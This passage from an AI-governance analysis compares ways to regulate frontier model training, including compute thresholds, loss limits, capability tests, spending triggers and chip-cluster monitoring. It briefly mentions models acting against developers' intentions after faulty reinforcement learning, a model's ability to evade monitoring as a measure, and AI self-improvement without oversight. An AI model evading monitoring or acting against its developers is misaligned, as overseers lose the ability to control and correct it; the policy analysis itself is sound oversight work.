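Model Y from the previous section used 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 8 × 10^23 of reasoning training. If it performs like a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, the right value of w is 20. If the developer used ten times as much reasoning training, and this was worth another threefold increase in pretraining, the model would perform like one with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, and the right w would be 8. A law that still set w at 20 would give a total of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the right figure and above the Californian threshold.

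A weight that fell as the training run got longer would fix the problem in this example. But Epoch AI points out that the value of reasoning training may also depend on the strength of the base model and the reward model, and that researchers understand these interactions poorly. A regulator would therefore have to guess the weight for each model.

A high weight on reinforcement learning would also encourage distillation. A developer could train one model with reinforcement learning and then fine-tune a second on its answers. The second model would gain much of the first's ability but add little to its compute count, because supervised fine-tuning would have a weight of 1.

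To close that gap, the law would have to count the compute used to train and run the teacher model. A developer that distils its own larger model knows that figure. But a full count would give even small models very large totals. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would have a higher total than R1, although it did worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming.

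If a teacher's compute counted toward its student's total, any model that learned from a teacher above the threshold would be above it too. A university group that repeated s1's $14 fine-tuning run with such a teacher would take on the same duties as a large laboratory, and it probably couldn't find out how much compute the teacher was trained with. Counting only teachers from the same company would exempt the university group, but it would also give laboratories a reason to use competitors' models as teachers instead of their own.

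Lowering the threshold over time is simpler. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. At that rate, the tenfold cut that Anthropic supports would make up for about two years of progress.

A schedule can still miss a sudden jump like the one from reasoning training. DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including its base model, so it would have stayed below even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An unweighted count also gives developers a reason to favor whichever training adds the most ability per operation, which is probably reinforcement learning for a laboratory that has done little of it.

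### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to support a different kind of limit. Developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and each would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position from the figures, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

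One advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that it would treat base models with the same loss alike, however much compute their training took. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because more efficient use of compute accounts for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Magic, for example, claims to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with a fiftieth of the compute, and a compute threshold could treat those two models very differently.

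Pachocki also named four difficulties, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, are only distantly related to evaluations that anyone could act on, and don't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December, and wants to help develop shared measures for pacing and considers it essential that AI systems not improve themselves without human oversight. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports three objections to using loss as the limit.

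Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal reports Kaplan's more general point that a low loss implies at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out much greater ability.

Developers can also manipulate the number by making the loss look worse, which Kaplan thinks would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. The loss on each of those tokens is 13.8, which adds about 0.13 to the average loss and nearly cancels OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra.

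An auditor would notice a missing letter, but small changes to the training schedule or the data would be much harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that the model is safe, because loss is at least a concrete number.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Such a cap could therefore slow capability gains while making each model riskier.

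Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could spend the pause finding better ways to train and have a stock of improvements ready when the limit rose. If gw is right that a backlog of improvements caused OpenAI's sharp fall in loss in 2026, a similar buildup has already happened once without a cap.

Reinforcement learning could not make up for a cap indefinitely. Given the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured, a laboratory limited to one base model should gain less and less from further reinforcement learning unless it keeps improving its methods.

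### How much a loss cap could slow progress

At fixed loss, open-weight reasoning models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Ivanov concludes that, if the same holds elsewhere, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The results below come from applying Ivanov's estimate and its range to that pace.

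| Share of progress that continues under a cap | Points gained a year | Time to gain 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.9 | 34 months |
| 52% | 7.3 | 23 months |
| 75% | 10.5 | 16 months |

Under the central estimate, abilities that would have taken a year to develop would take almost two under the cap. The delay would be useful if people used it to improve monitoring, but the cap might barely slow some laboratories for a while. For instance, a cap set at GPT-4o's level would not have delayed o3.

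Ivanov's "at most" is not a strict bound, because a cap would change the conditions behind the estimate. Laboratories would move money and researchers into post-training, which could speed up progress at fixed loss. But a cap that slowed closed models would leave open-weight developers with weaker teacher models and less to gain from distillation.

Limiting only reasoning training would probably also leave much progress unaffected. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improve by 6 points a year, or 43% of the pace at the frontier. The figure is rough because those models receive other kinds of post-training and laboratories have largely moved their effort elsewhere.

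Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody would train a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good but worse than other ways of pacing development, and that it could be part of a larger agreement. That seems right, because a loss limit covers efficient pretraining, which compute thresholds miss, but another measure would have to cover everything after pretraining.

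Kaplan proposes three such measures: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These could work alongside Amodei's proposal that a laboratory wait for a set period after training an internal model that advances the frontier before using it to develop stronger AI. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Like a loss limit, a pretraining delay alone leaves a gap, because the company can keep post-training the models it already has.

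### Capability tests as the trigger

A law could instead impose duties when tests show that a model has specified capabilities. Large developers already use a voluntary version of this approach. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies specify dangerous capabilities in advance and use test results when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

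Some of the tests simulate a whole threat. To assess how much a model helps with a biological attack, for instance, testers can ask novices to carry out a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how many succeed. These tests measure the model's ability whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a teacher model, so they count post-training gains that a loss limit misses.

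The results can be hard to turn into a legal trigger, though. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The estimated benefit is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the law's trigger is 20 points, this experiment can't show whether the model is above or below it. Repeating the test with 1,000 people in each group would shrink the margin to about 3 points, but few companies would want to do that for every release.

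Another weakness is that testing comes late. By the time there is a model to test, someone could steal its parameters, and the laboratory may already be using it internally. Testing several times during reinforcement learning would shorten the delay but cost more.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, covering software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The low forecast assumes nobody has optimised the agent, and the high one assumes better prompts, tools and surrounding software. A regulator who tests a model with a plain prompt measures something closer to the low forecast, while a determined user may get performance closer to the high one.

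For open-weight models, testers also have to consider what other people's training could add. A test of DeepSeek's V3 base model as released would have shown little of the mathematical ability that R1-Zero gained from some cheap reinforcement learning. A sensible test of an open-weight model would include a modest round of post-training, aimed at the dangerous skill, before the regulator decides whether the model exceeds the threshold.

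A capability trigger would make companies prefer low scores, whereas on public leaderboards they publish their best results. A company might therefore test with poor prompts or stop as soon as a result looked safe. It might also remove the dangerous skill from the model, which is what the law is meant to achieve. To make the results credible, Kaplan proposes placing auditors inside the laboratories, where they could check models that outsiders can't reach.

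Tests also go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve. Epoch AI recommends combining compute counts with benchmarks and expert testing.

### Rules based on the developer

Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations, which avoids having to define each kind of compute. California's SB 53 already places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, but only if they also pass the compute threshold. If the law dropped the compute condition, Anthropic would have the same duties for all its Claude models, however little compute each one took.

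Research spending is probably a better trigger than revenue. A retailer with billions in sales may only fine-tune a small chatbot, while a new laboratory can spend billions from investors before it sells anything. A trigger of $1 billion a year in research compute would cover OpenAI, which passed that level in 2024, and Anthropic, which passed it within the first half of 2026. Neither company could avoid the trigger by moving money from pretraining to post-training, or from final training runs to experiments.

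MiniMax and Z.ai would have been far below the trigger in the years that Denain and Wu studied. A small company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further would also be far below it. A lower trigger would cover some of these companies, but a trigger low enough to cover a run as cheap as R1's $294,000 post-training would also cover ordinary businesses.

How much it matters that the rules leave out small companies depends on what the rules are for. If regulators want early knowledge of new abilities, they can get most of it from the largest laboratories, because smaller developers usually follow some months later. If they want safeguards on every capable model, the omission is serious, because knowing what a large laboratory's model can do gives them no authority over a similar model from another developer.

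*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting how much compute a company may use to improve AI capabilities. The limit would apply across the whole company, so companies could not avoid it by shifting compute between pretraining and post-training. Its success depends on a definition of capabilities work that still covers projects companies rename to avoid the limit.

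The simplest definition of capabilities work would include everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety work, so that companies can use their remaining compute on it. They would also exempt some of the compute that gives outsiders access to models, because access spreads power and information. In doubtful cases they would count an activity as capabilities work, because wrongly including harmless work does less damage than wrongly exempting work that speeds up progress.

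Post-training produces many of the doubtful cases. For example, training a model to follow instructions carefully makes it safer in some ways and more useful in many others. If safety's share of Anthropic's research compute jumped from the 6% it reported to 30% under a cap, an auditor would at least have a reason to investigate.

A company-wide limit on compute would probably slow research proportionally less than it cut compute. In Tadepalli's model, halving research compute with the same amount of labour would slow software progress to 73% of its previous pace (0.5^0.45). Laboratories would have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer experiments.

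### Agreements that monitor large clusters

Inspectors enforcing an international agreement can't easily check what every company trains, but they can try to monitor the large clusters of chips that big training runs need. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal in which developers would share improvements in training methods publicly. The proposal assumes this is safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model with those methods. The monitored projects would have to make enough progress before developers using smaller, unmonitored clusters caught up.

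The time available depends on three quantities. Let D be the compute a dangerous model needs today, U the largest run that someone could complete without inspectors noticing, and f the factor by which better methods cut the requirement each year. If U stays the same, the number of years before a hidden project can build the model is

T = log(D / U) / log(f)

To use invented values, suppose U is 10^25 FLOP and f is 3. If D is 10^27, monitoring gives 4.2 years. If D is only 10^26, it gives 2.1 years, and if methods also improve fivefold a year instead of threefold, it gives 1.4. A commenter on backslashN's post concluded from Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute that frontier models need less compute than people had thought and that better methods are easier to find. The commenter inferred that covert projects are therefore easier and a pause can't last as long.

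Post-training makes the problem worse when a strong base model's weights are already public, because D is then only the compute a hidden group needs for the remaining training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only about 500 chips, a cluster that inspectors could easily overlook under an agreement aimed at large sites. An agreement would therefore have to cover the release of model weights as well as chips. Inspectors might also struggle to recognise reinforcement learning, since much of it is the same kind of computation as answering customers' questions.

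Nesov, however, expects the strongest models to keep needing very large training runs. Nesov guesses that a model at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more than 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods, and that Anthropic's next, larger model may take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone. Nesov also lowered an earlier guess about the size of the cluster behind the Opus 4 models from 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000.

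Even the lower number of chips would be hard to hide. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 25% utilisation, 25,000 chips would take about six months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 chips would take almost 13 years. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^25 FLOP, however, 1,000 chips could finish in about 15 months.

Nesov's reply is good evidence that inspectors could keep monitoring the leading laboratories for some time, but weaker evidence that they could prevent others from acquiring any particular ability, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling as the frontier advances. Monitoring gives more time if an agreement also slows the spread of new training methods, which is the opposite of what Plan A proposes.

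The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it measures | Does post-training escape? | Likely response from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted compute | Training operations, with extra weight on reinforcement learning | No, but the right weight keeps changing | More distillation |
| Counting the teacher | Compute for both teacher and student | Distillation doesn't, if the developer knows the teacher's compute | Learning from other companies' models |
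| Falling threshold | Training operations | Often, when a small run brings a large gain | Whatever training adds most per operation |
| Loss limit | How well the base model predicts text | Yes | More reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | What the finished model can do | No, if the testers try hard enough | Weaker testing, or removal of dangerous skills |
| Research spending | Size of the developer | Only at small companies | Little change in the balance between stages |
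| Cluster monitoring | Use of large numbers of chips | Yes, if a strong base model is public | Smaller clusters and more efficient methods |
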